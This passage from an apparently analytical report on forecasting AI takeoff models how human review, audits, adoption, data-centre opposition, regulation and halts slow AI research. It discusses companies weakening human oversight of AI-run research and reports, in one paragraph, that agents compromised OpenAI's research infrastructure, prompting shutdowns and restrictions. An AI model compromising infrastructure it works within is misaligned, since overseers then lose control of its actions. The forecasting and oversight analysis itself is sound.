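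But human judgement is less reliable than the 77% suggests. Before they discussed the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only pairs where a researcher was confident after discussion and saw a large difference in quality. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would prove valuable. Some of the models' errors may be easy to correct. Models gave too much weight to the question that had prompted a proposal, and on 18 pairs that shared a question, their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the question was hidden.

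Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, objects that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He thinks research taste may be improving more slowly than most skills, but probably still fast, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. This objection applies to Bodkin's assumption, which is about the rate of improvement, whereas a single round of *TASTE* measures only the current level.

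The slow rate is therefore plausible but unmeasured, and small changes to it have a large effect on the timeline. If AI improved by one standard deviation a year instead of half, it would gain three standard deviations in three years instead of six. Raising the rate from one to three a year would save only two more years. June 2027 and February 2029 are reasonable early and late ends for this model's range. Running the same test of judgement on each new generation of AI models would help narrow it.

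### Requiring people to understand AI's work

Bodkin also considers a case in which people have to understand AI's research and take responsibility for it, which adds to researchers' work of judging and overseeing. Amdahl's law applies here too, but the limit comes from a rule rather than a technical obstacle. Suppose each experiment takes a researcher two hours to implement, one to judge and one to oversee, so that the researcher can handle ten experiments in a 40-hour week. If AI takes over implementation and oversight, the number rises to 40, but if the researcher must also spend an hour understanding each experiment, it rises only to 20. If AI later takes over the judging too, the researcher can still handle no more than 40, whereas without the requirement human time would impose no limit.

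*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way to enforce such a requirement. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the team responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. The team would need to thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, but wouldn't have to explain a model's inner workings better than the rest of the field can. If the team failed, it would have to pause that work and any release that depended on it until it had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything.

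The audits themselves might cause little delay. If auditors examined 5% of projects and a tenth of those failed, one project in 200 would stop. Most of the delay would come from preparation, because any team might face an audit and would therefore have to understand its own work. The amount of preparation depends on how the company divides up its research. Bodkin and colleagues would allow one audited contribution to cover hundreds of agent runs, so the number of contributions could grow much more slowly than the amount of AI work. They know of no published scheme for frontier AI that makes continued development depend on such understanding, so a forecaster should treat the requirement as a separate scenario with its own probability and leave it out of the central case.

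### Competition and the removal of human steps

The opposing view is that competition will lead companies to remove the human steps that slow them down, since automating research would give a company a major advantage over its rivals. There are signs that review is already weakening. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer for accounts that ran fleets of agents. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more. They also cite Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Cherny says that people at Anthropic step in only when something unusual happens, and that the company is moving towards a stage where AI starts most of the agents itself.

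Companies have the strongest reason to remove steps that recur often. Thousands of code reviews a day take up a lot of staff time, while a week's wait for approval adds only about 4% to a six-month training cycle. If AI shortened the cycle to a month, the same wait would add almost 25%. A forecaster might therefore keep approval delays constant at first, then assume companies become more likely to cut them as research speeds up.

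But safety concerns can add friction. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it under tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

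In the week after the August restriction, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed, but researchers moved other work onto most of the freed chips. The published figures imply that total computing fell by only about 2%. A model that treated the freed chips as idle would overstate the friction, though research on other models may have been less valuable.

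Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules. Mandatory rules would make companies more likely to keep human steps in AI research, because they could do so without falling behind rivals that had dropped them.

If the competitive view is right, companies' lists of what AI may do without approval should expand from routine code changes to decisions such as starting a large training run. Approval times should also shrink, and managers should lift restrictions quickly when a rival pulls ahead. A company would also have to compare the faults in closely and lightly reviewed work to find out whether dropping a review step speeds up research. Chan and colleagues rate permission lists among the easiest indicators for companies to track and this comparison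 of faults as the hardest, so the public may learn that a company has removed a step well before anyone knows whether the removal led to more faults.

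## Modelling frictions outside AI companies: adoption, revenue, construction and law

Once a company releases a model, the company's progress also depends on customers, investors, builders and governments. Most friction outside the company can slow capability takeoff only by weakening the long loop, in which revenue pays for more computing power and data. A forecaster therefore needs a rough estimate of that loop's strength.

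### The economic feedback loop

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors at once. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

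Two sectors can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.6% and in chips by 0.5%, and a 1% improvement in chips raises both by 0.5%. The combined strength of such a system is the dominant eigenvalue of the table of elasticities. For two sectors it is:

combined strength = average own effect + √((half the difference between own effects)² + product of cross effects)

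The combined strength here is 1.05, just above the threshold of 1, although each sector's effect on itself is far below 1. If friction halved the effect of better software on chips, it would fall to 0.91 and growth would slow down.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. This holds even with bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Frictions such as licensing rules and cautious customers matter because they slow that spread.

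Cunningham and colleagues apply the same framework to AI capability. Progress keeps accelerating if:

short loop + training loop + experiment loop > 1

Each part is a product of elasticities:

- **Short loop** = effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability ÷ β
- **Training loop** = effect of capability on revenue × (effect of training compute on capability + effect of data on capability)
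- **Experiment loop** = effect of capability on revenue × effect of research computing on research × effect of efficiency on capability ÷ β

"Research" means the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency, and research computing includes both the chips that run AI researchers and those that run experiments. The short loop restates the earlier condition. The direct effect of past progress is 1 − β, so the loop through capability has to exceed β. Dividing that loop by β sets the threshold at 1. The other two parts would be zero if better AI earned no extra revenue.

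A developer could in principle accelerate without better algorithms, just by selling each model and using the proceeds to train a larger one.

Nobody has properly estimated this condition, but rough figures show how much could depend on customers. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, in which each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) adds about 9% to research effort, implies a short loop of about 0.6. For the other parts, we can measure capability by effective compute, so that 1% more training compute means 1% more capability. If training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows about 13.5-fold. AI developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If better AI caused all of that growth, 1% more capability would raise revenue by about 0.42% (log 3 / log 13.5).

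Part of the growth must come from new customers for existing models, though. The second row of the table assumes that wider adoption alone would have raised revenue by 55% a year. The experiment loop assumes that computing takes two thirds of research spending, a share that equals computing's elasticity if the company spends efficiently. The table leaves out data.

| Revenue growth that comes from better AI | Effect of capability on revenue | Training loop | Experiment loop | Sum with short loop |
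|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| What remains after subtracting wider adoption | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| Half of what remains | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The short loop may well be weaker than 0.6, because that estimate assumes a fourfold labour uplift, which is probably too high. But if the loop's strength is close to 0.6, whether AI progress sustains itself could depend on revenue from customers.

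Each outside friction weakens a different elasticity. Slow adoption reduces the effect of capability on revenue, which weakens both the training loop and the experiment loop. Privacy rules reduce the effect of data. The condition assumes that 1% more revenue raises yearly computing purchases by 1%. If construction permits limited that increase to 0.5%, both loops would be half as strong. None of these frictions changes the short loop.

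The sum determines whether growth accelerates, but not how fast. A data centre that takes three years to build has the same effect on the formula as one that takes three months. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the research loop, so a forecaster has to model the delays separately.

### Adoption and the J-curve

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. A few firms try the technology, others copy them, and adoption slows when few firms are left. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

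share of firms using AI in year t = c ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

The ceiling c is the share that will ever adopt, k is the speed at which adoption spreads, and m is the year in which adoption reaches half of the ceiling. If c is 100%, k is 0.44 and m is year seven, 10% of firms use AI after two years, 50% after seven and 90% after twelve. Early in the curve, the number of users grows by about 55% a year, the figure used in the table.

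The three parameters correspond to different frictions. A law that bans AI from some kinds of work lowers c. Difficult integration and slow retraining lower k. A long wait before the first firms can get approval raises m. A forecaster's choice of parameter matters because better AI might double k by making installation easier without changing a legal ceiling.

The curve also limits how long adoption can raise growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of an invention that raised productivity growth only while it spread, but left output per hour permanently higher. If AI made each adopting firm 20% more productive, adoption along the curve above would add about two percentage points to annual growth at the midpoint, but only 0.8 points when adoption was at 10%, and even less at 90%. For growth to stay high, AI has to keep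 improving or speed up innovation.

Adopting AI can also lower a firm's measured productivity at first. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Firms put staff time into new procedures and training, and official statistics mostly don't count the result as investment. Suppose a company's annual output falls from $100 million to $94 million for two years while it reorganises, then rises to $110 million because of AI. The company makes up the lost output early in the fourth year, but a survey in the second year would show only a loss.

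Fast AI progress could prolong the dip. If a much better system will arrive in a year and require a different reorganisation, the company has a reason to wait.

Factories took decades to reorganise around electric power, a change the economic historian Paul David called "a long-delayed and far from automatic business" (quoted in Rinehart's 2026 testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee). Firms can buy AI over the internet without building anything, so they mostly avoid the physical part of that delay, but they still have to reassign work and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

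Survey data from early 2026 fit a slow start. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, surveyed more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. The expected productivity gain is just under half a percentage point a year, close to Tyler Cowen's guess for the whole economy.

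These answers are good evidence that the effects were still small, but they are of limited use for predicting what comes next. Capable AI agents were not available for most of the three years. Firms would also give similar answers whether the effects were early on an S-curve, at the bottom of a J-curve, or small because the technology is of little use to most firms. Following the same firms over time would help test the J-curve explanation, because if it is right, the earliest adopters should show gains first.

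Revenue is also a poor measure of AI's value. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that consumers value chatbots at substantially more than they pay for them. That extra value is part of AI's impact, but developers don't receive it as revenue they could spend on chips.

### Weak links in the economy

Even widespread adoption may raise output only modestly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but their users aren't 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. Jones calls tasks that limit output in this way weak links. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026),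 those inventions may all have been necessary just to keep growth at 2%, and AI could be the next such invention.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that currently pays for those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The exponent differs from the one in Tadepalli's ceiling because s measures spending instead of the number of tasks, and because nobody moves to other work in this calculation.

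| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Gain from infinite software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Cognitive workers receive about half of all pay in this example, so moving them all to the remaining human tasks would double the labour available there. If they were as good at the new work as the people already doing it, output would rise by about 48%, compared with 19% if nobody changed jobs. The difference is a rough measure of how much slow retraining could reduce the gain.

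A legal requirement for human approval can also create a weak link, and Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't distinguish such a requirement from a task that machines can't do.

#### Slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation spreads. In their model, better machines take over more tasks, including research, and the extra research improves the machines. If machines improve about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as is typical of US business since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If they improve 9.5 points faster, as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

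The model has a rough test for whether growth will explode:

(people's own productivity growth + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ current growth > 1

The automation rate is how fast the share of tasks that people do is shrinking. If people improve by 0.5% a year, σ is 0.3 and current growth is 3%, the threshold is an automation rate of 1.75% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate a rate of 1.7% for US business and 4% for the computer industry. The economy is therefore close to the threshold in this model, and small measurement errors could put it on either side. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over, a measurement they call "heroic".

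Crossing the threshold wouldn't bring a sudden change. At historical rates of automation, a path in which machines eventually do every task looks almost the same for 75 years as one in which people always keep 3% of tasks. So a forecaster can't use economic data from the next decade to work out which path the world is on.

Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in a newer version of the model, mainly because he expects automation to start earlier than Jones allows. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes most of the wider disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. A survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), similarly found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly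 capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

The model's main weakness as a guide to AI is that it bases the pace of automation on past machines that each did a few tasks. A system that learns new tasks by itself could automate the weak links much faster than combine harvesters or spreadsheets did. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive if AI can broadly replace human labour. But it also concluded that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted. That still seems fair, because the strength of regulation and the physical limits on production remain uncertain.

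We can infer little about capability takeoff from weak links, because the money AI developers need is small compared with GDP. Software is 2% of the US economy, or about $600 billion a year. A developer that captured half of that spending would earn $300 billion, enough to pay for enormous data centres, even if GDP barely changed. Jones warns that weak links may speed up the risks from AI, because breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. A criminal, for example, can use AI to attack the financial system without waiting for banks to adopt it.

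### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research could speed up enormously while AI remains mediocre at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues model this by distinguishing narrow capability, which is skill at improving algorithms, from broad capability, which is skill at the work that raises economic output. The short loop requires only narrow capability.

Broad capability accelerates as well only if better algorithms keep helping with it. The condition becomes:

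direct effect of past progress + loop through narrow capability + change in pass-through > 1

Pass-through is the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency. The last part of the formula is the percentage change in pass-through for each 1% gain in efficiency, which is negative if pass-through is falling. Suppose the first two parts add up to 1.2 and the third is −0.3. Each doubling of efficiency then makes efficiency grow 15% faster but reduces pass-through by 19%, so broad capability grows about 7% more slowly after each doubling, even though research is accelerating.

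Pass-through would fall if skill at ordinary work depended on data that a laboratory can't generate. This restates Reed's objection as an elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term, capability is more likely to accelerate narrowly than broadly. They expect the narrow acceleration to include other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and much of programming, while messier fields lag.

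An acceleration confined to AI research could spread to other work. AI might discover an algorithm for learning from few examples or for continuing to learn on the job, and pass-through would then jump. Forecasters therefore need separate capability curves for AI research and for other work, along with a probability that the two converge. A model with only one curve will predict economic effects too early whenever the lead is confined to AI research, and will overstate the revenue available for the long loop.

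### Construction and finance

Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Cancellations over the previous three years came to $85 billion. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

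The cancellations are small next to what companies are spending. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) reports plans for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The $85 billion in cancelled projects is less than an eighth of the four companies' combined plans for the year. This comparison may overstate the loss, because some cancelled projects will go ahead in other towns. But it leaves out projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition.

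When computing capacity is growing very fast, losing some of it causes only a short delay. Worldwide AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. If opposition permanently removed a tenth of all new capacity, the total would reach any given level about one month late. Removing half would delay it by seven months. A lower growth rate has a larger effect because the delay keeps getting longer. If capacity doubled each year instead of growing 3.3-fold, it would be about 15 months behind after three years and would fall another five months behind with every further year. The effect of local opposition therefore depends on whether it removes particular projects or limits how much the whole industry can build each year.

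Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower growth in computing power would affect AI capability. METR's time horizon and training compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Given these trends, their model, in which spending on computing also drives algorithmic progress, implies that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power. Using OpenAI's projections of its computing power, they find that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

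Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months while training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Under the rule, if compute growth fell to twofold a year, each doubling would take 8.7 months. An eightfold increase in the time horizon would then take 26 months instead of 12.

The seven-year figure depends on an assumption that rules out a software intelligence explosion. If the short loop is strong enough to sustain itself, slower growth in computing causes a much smaller delay. Time horizons have also grown faster since the paper appeared, so its dates are less useful than the proportional rule.

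Computing could matter even with excellent automated researchers, because some algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With 100 units of training compute, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing more. If compute limits the gains from better algorithms in this way, a halt in construction would eventually halt AI progress. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale only because they expected ever more chips. If chips became scarce, they would have a reason to look for other kinds of algorithm.

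#### Who pays before customers do

Slow adoption doesn't immediately cut AI developers' funding, because their budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some unrelated items. These commitments will keep adding computing power for a while even if customer demand is weaker than expected.

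They also make the companies more vulnerable later. The building boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will rise from about $410 billion in 2025 to as much as $740 billion in 2026, or 1.8 times as much. At that rate, it would pass $7 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of the current US economy. Investors can't fund many years of such growth on expectations alone. Long before 2030, either AI revenue has to grow enormously or the growth in spending has to slow. At that point, slow adoption in hospitals, banks and factories also slows AI research, because it limits the revenue available to fund it.

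### Approval by stages and sudden reversal

In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the company Nolla Health write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The state relaxes supervision in stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician has to approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and after that checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

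These stages depend on the number of patients, so a popular service gets through them sooner. At 20 patients a day, the company would finish the first two stages in 25 days, whereas at two a day it would need more than eight months. Forecasters should therefore model such a rule as a quantity of supervised work rather than as a fixed delay. They also need to know whether each new version of the AI has to start again from the first patient, since frequent updates could then keep the service under close supervision permanently.

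Extending permission to other medicines and places will probably take much longer than the stages themselves. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications, but a renewal continues a decision that a doctor has made. If permission for each new group of medicines took nine months to negotiate, ten groups would take seven and a half years one after another, or nine months if regulators handled them all at once, and better AI doesn't determine which approach regulators take.

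Regulators can also narrow permission they have already given, as California did with driverless cars. On 11 November 2026, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that the company kept operating on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

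The ban came despite a good average record. In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A forecast based only on average safety would have missed the ban, because regulators were responding to a particular kind of failure. The cars also share the same software, so a fault in one is a reason to stop all of them, which isn't true of human drivers.

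In the adoption formula, a reversal like this lowers the ceiling overnight and may raise it again months later. A smooth curve with a lower k would misstate adoption both before and after the ban. The reversal was also partial, since the cars lost access to freeways but not to city streets. A model that allows only full permission or a complete ban would overstate the effect.

Neither case has much effect on AI research. If Waymo earned $20 a ride, half a million rides a week would bring in about $520 million a year, or 0.25% of what its parent, Alphabet, planned to invest in 2026. Rules about releasing general-purpose models are different because they affect all of a developer's customers at once. Cunningham and colleagues point to the Trump administration's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign that even a government that had favoured light regulation may intervene. They argue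 that even minor friction in releasing models slows revenue and later growth, as long as AI progress depends on more computing.

### How long outside friction takes to affect AI research

Slow adoption affects research only after a chain of delays. Customers put off adopting AI this year, the developer and its investors reduce next year's orders, and up to three years later fewer data centres open. The times in the table are rough estimates made by adding up such delays.

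| Friction | What it weakens | Time before it slows AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Firms reorganise slowly, or regulators restrict particular uses | Effect of capability on revenue | Two to four years |
| A government delays the release of a general-purpose model | Effect of capability on revenue, and data from customers | Months for data, two to four years for computing |
| Customers or privacy rules keep data from developers | Effect of data on capability | Months, for skills that AI can't practise in a laboratory |
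| Local opponents block a data centre | Computing power per dollar of revenue | Until the data centre would have opened, often two to three years |
| Investors lose confidence | Budget for computing and staff | Months, if the developer spends more than it earns |
| Weak links hold down GDP | Money available in the whole economy | Many years, until AI spending is a large share of GDP |

The wider economy can affect AI research most quickly through investors' confidence. A disappointing year for adoption would take years to affect computing power directly, but it could affect research within months if it made investors doubt the whole business. A forecaster should therefore give a loss of funding its own probability.

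The November 2026 ballot measures would hardly affect a one-year capability takeoff that began in 2027, but they could substantially lengthen one that took six or eight years. Friction in acne prescriptions, freeway driving and the retraining of office workers would delay AI's impact in either case, but would barely change when AI surpassed the best human experts.

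## Putting frictions into a takeoff forecast: a worked example

A model simple enough to check with a calculator can compare the effects of different frictions. The one used here comes from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), in which the economist Li Gan asks how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI. Gan starts from a baseline for how fast AI would advance without an agreement, which covers only capability takeoff. The friction calculations below are illustrations built on the paper's equation and are not Gan's own.

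### The baseline

Takeoff starts at the Automated Coder and ends at Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Capability | 0 at the Automated Coder, 1 at TED-AI |
| t | Months since the Automated Coder | |
| T | Length of takeoff in months | 18 in the baseline |
| b | Pace at the start, as a share of the capability range per month | 0.01235 |
| 2^(t/12) | Research capacity, relative to the start | Doubles every year |
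| 10^F | How much faster better AI makes research | Rises from 1 to 10 |

The equation multiplies the last three:

pace of F = b × 2^(t/12) × 10^F

Gan assumes that the developer's computing power doubles every six months. Research capacity doubles only once a year because the elasticity of research speed with respect to computing power is 0.5, so four times the computing power gives twice the speed.

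The length of takeoff depends on how much research it requires and how quickly the company can do it. One unit is the research the company could do in a month with its starting capacity and no further help from better AI. Crossing the whole capability range at the starting pace would take 1 ÷ b, or 81 units. Better AI reduces this, because each step at capability F takes only 1/10^F as much research. The average of 1/10^F over the range is 0.9 ÷ ln 10, or 0.391, so the company needs 81 × 0.391 = 31.7 units.

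By month T, growing capacity has supplied 17.3 × (2^(T/12) − 1) units, where 17.3 is 12 ÷ ln 2. If N is the number of units the company needs, then:

T = 12 × log₂(1 + N ÷ 17.3)

When N is 31.7, T is 18 months. The first half of the capability range uses 24 of the 31.7 units and takes 15.1 months, while the second half takes only 2.9 months. By the end, research is 28 times as fast as at the start. Better AI contributes a factor of 10, and greater capacity a factor of 2.8.

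The 18 months is an assumption that Gan built into the model through the choice of b. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where the project offered a year and a half "for the sake of example" and described itself as highly uncertain about takeoff speed. Gan notes that published forecasts from the AI Futures Model put the median length of this stretch between 9 and 18 months. They also leave a one-in-ten chance that it lasts at least 3.6 years in one forecast and at least 15.5 years in another. These differences are far larger than the effect of most frictions below, so the example is much more useful for comparing frictions than for predicting a date.

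Takeoff also takes longer if capacity grows more slowly. In ronbodkin's November model, computing power grows by about 180% a year, or 2.8-fold, instead of fourfold. With that growth rate and the same b, takeoff takes 20 months. If capacity didn't grow at all, takeoff would take almost 32.

### Research time that never speeds up

Suppose that a share p of research time, measured at the start, goes on steps that better AI can't speed up, such as decisions that a company reserves for people. Amdahl's law then gives the speed-up for research as a whole, S:

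1 ÷ S = p + (1 − p) ÷ 10^F

The average of the right-hand side over the capability range is p + (1 − p) × 0.391. If p is 20%, the average is 0.513, so the company needs 81 × 0.513 = 41.5 units of research instead of 31.7, and takeoff takes 21.2 months.

| Share that never speeds up | Research needed | Length of takeoff | Final speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 units | 18 months | 10 times |
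| 20% | 41.5 units | 21 months | 3.6 times |
| 50% | 56.3 units | 25 months | 1.8 times |
| All | 81 units | 30 months | None |

When p is 20%, the final speed-up falls by almost two thirds, but takeoff lengthens by less than a fifth. This is partly because AI's contribution is still modest for most of the 18 months, so losing some of it adds little delay. Growing capacity also helps the company catch up. In a slower version of the model that Gan uses as a check, takeoff takes 36 months, and setting p to 20% adds about four months.

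These results depend on what "never speeds up" means. The calculation assumes that extra capacity still shortens the slow steps, as it might if a company hired more reviewers whenever it bought more chips. If the slow steps instead take a fixed number of months whatever the company buys, they account for about 16 months of waiting (20% of 81), spread over the capability range, and takeoff takes about 29 months instead of 21. A forecaster who writes "20% of research needs people" should specify whether adding people or money would shorten that work, because this assumption matters more here than the difference between 20% and 50%.

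### A six-month halt

If the company stops capability research for six months at the halfway point, it resumes at month 21.1 with 7.6 units still to do. But it has kept receiving chips, so its research capacity is now 3.38 times the starting level instead of 2.39. To find the new end date:

17.3 × (2^(T/12) − 3.38) = 7.6

This gives a T of 23.2 months, so a six-month halt delays the end by 5.2 months. The same halt at the start would delay it by only 2.4 months, because the company would have much more of its research left to do with the extra chips. If chip deliveries stopped as well, either halt would delay the end by the full six months.

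Whether to halt AI development is already a political question. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours slowing development but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, and that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. A forecast should treat a halt of many years differently from a six-month one, because the longer halt would probably require an international agreement that might break down.

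In the main example in Gan's paper, both countries freeze capability with one of them six months behind. If the follower secretly broke the freeze at once, it would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. If it waited a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because its stock of chips keeps growing. The leader therefore has less and less time to detect cheating and respond, so deterring it takes more inspection. In this example, inspection starts to cost more than the agreement is worth to the two countries at around month 19. Halving the cost of inspection moves that date to month 32, while doubling it means the agreement never starts.

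Gan chose the costs and national payoffs without data, so month 19 is not a prediction. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that forecasters should treat a halt as more likely to collapse the longer it lasts, unless the agreement also limits chips. In the model, the follower's catch-up time would stay at its starting length if its research capacity didn't grow.

### A monthly chance of being stopped

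Now suppose that each month there is a 2% chance that a court, a government or the company itself ends the project for good. The share of possible paths that reach TED-AI is:

share that finish = (1 − 0.02)^T

If each path has a 2% chance per month of stopping permanently, about 70% (0.98^18) last the 18 months needed to finish. A forecast should give both that probability and the 18-month finish time, because the other 30% never finish. At 4% a month, only 48% would finish, so the median path would have no finish date.

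If 20% of research time never speeds up, takeoff lasts longer and the share that finish, at 2% a month, falls to 65%. But some causes of a halt depend on progress and not on time. A law might require a licence at a certain capability, for example, or a new ability might alarm the public. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes this distinction for the risk of catastrophe, separating danger that builds up with each month from danger that comes with each gain in capability. The same idea works for the chance of being stopped:

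share that finish = e^−(h × T + k)

Here h is the monthly rate and k is the total risk from crossing the capability range. If k is 0.36 and h is zero, 70% of paths finish whether takeoff lasts one year or ten. Lawsuits and elections mostly belong in h, and capability thresholds in k.

### A lag in adoption

The frictions so far slow or stop capability. A lag between a capability's arrival and its use leaves the capability curve where it is and moves only the impact curve:

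impact at month t = F at month (t − L)

If the lag, L, is 24 months, TED-AI still arrives at month 18 but does not have its full effect on the economy until month 42. The lag could in principle also reduce the revenue available for chips, but there is little time for that in an 18-month takeoff.

If the lag shrinks as AI improves, more advanced systems can finish spreading before earlier ones. Suppose the lag falls steadily from 24 months for the Automated Coder to 12 months for TED-AI. Systems at the halfway point, which appear in month 15, would take 18 months to spread and finish in month 33. TED-AI would finish spreading in month 30. Many customers would skip the intermediate systems, and most of the impact would arrive at about the same time. Firms that looked slow in month 28 could therefore be about to change very suddenly.

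The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect much longer lags. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but think that growth in advanced economies is extremely unlikely to exceed 10% a year in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline, and borrow Milton Friedman's phrase about monetary policy, "long and variable lags". The variation in lags matters as much as their length. If half of the economy takes one year to adopt TED-AI and the other half takes five, half of the impact arrives at month 30 and the rest at month 78. Using the average lag of three years would wrongly put all of the impact at month 54.

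### Constant, shrinking and growing friction

The calculation with a fixed 20% assumes that people keep doing the same work throughout. Narayanan expects this to be roughly true of the work between tasks. But AI might take over the slow steps, or faster research might make them slower. Each possibility has its own equation for S.

Constant friction:

1 ÷ S = p + (1 − p) ÷ 10^F

Shrinking friction, where AI gradually takes over the slow steps until none are left at TED-AI:

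1 ÷ S = p × (1 − F) + (1 − p × (1 − F)) ÷ 10^F

Growing friction, where the slow steps take longer in proportion to how much AI has sped up research:

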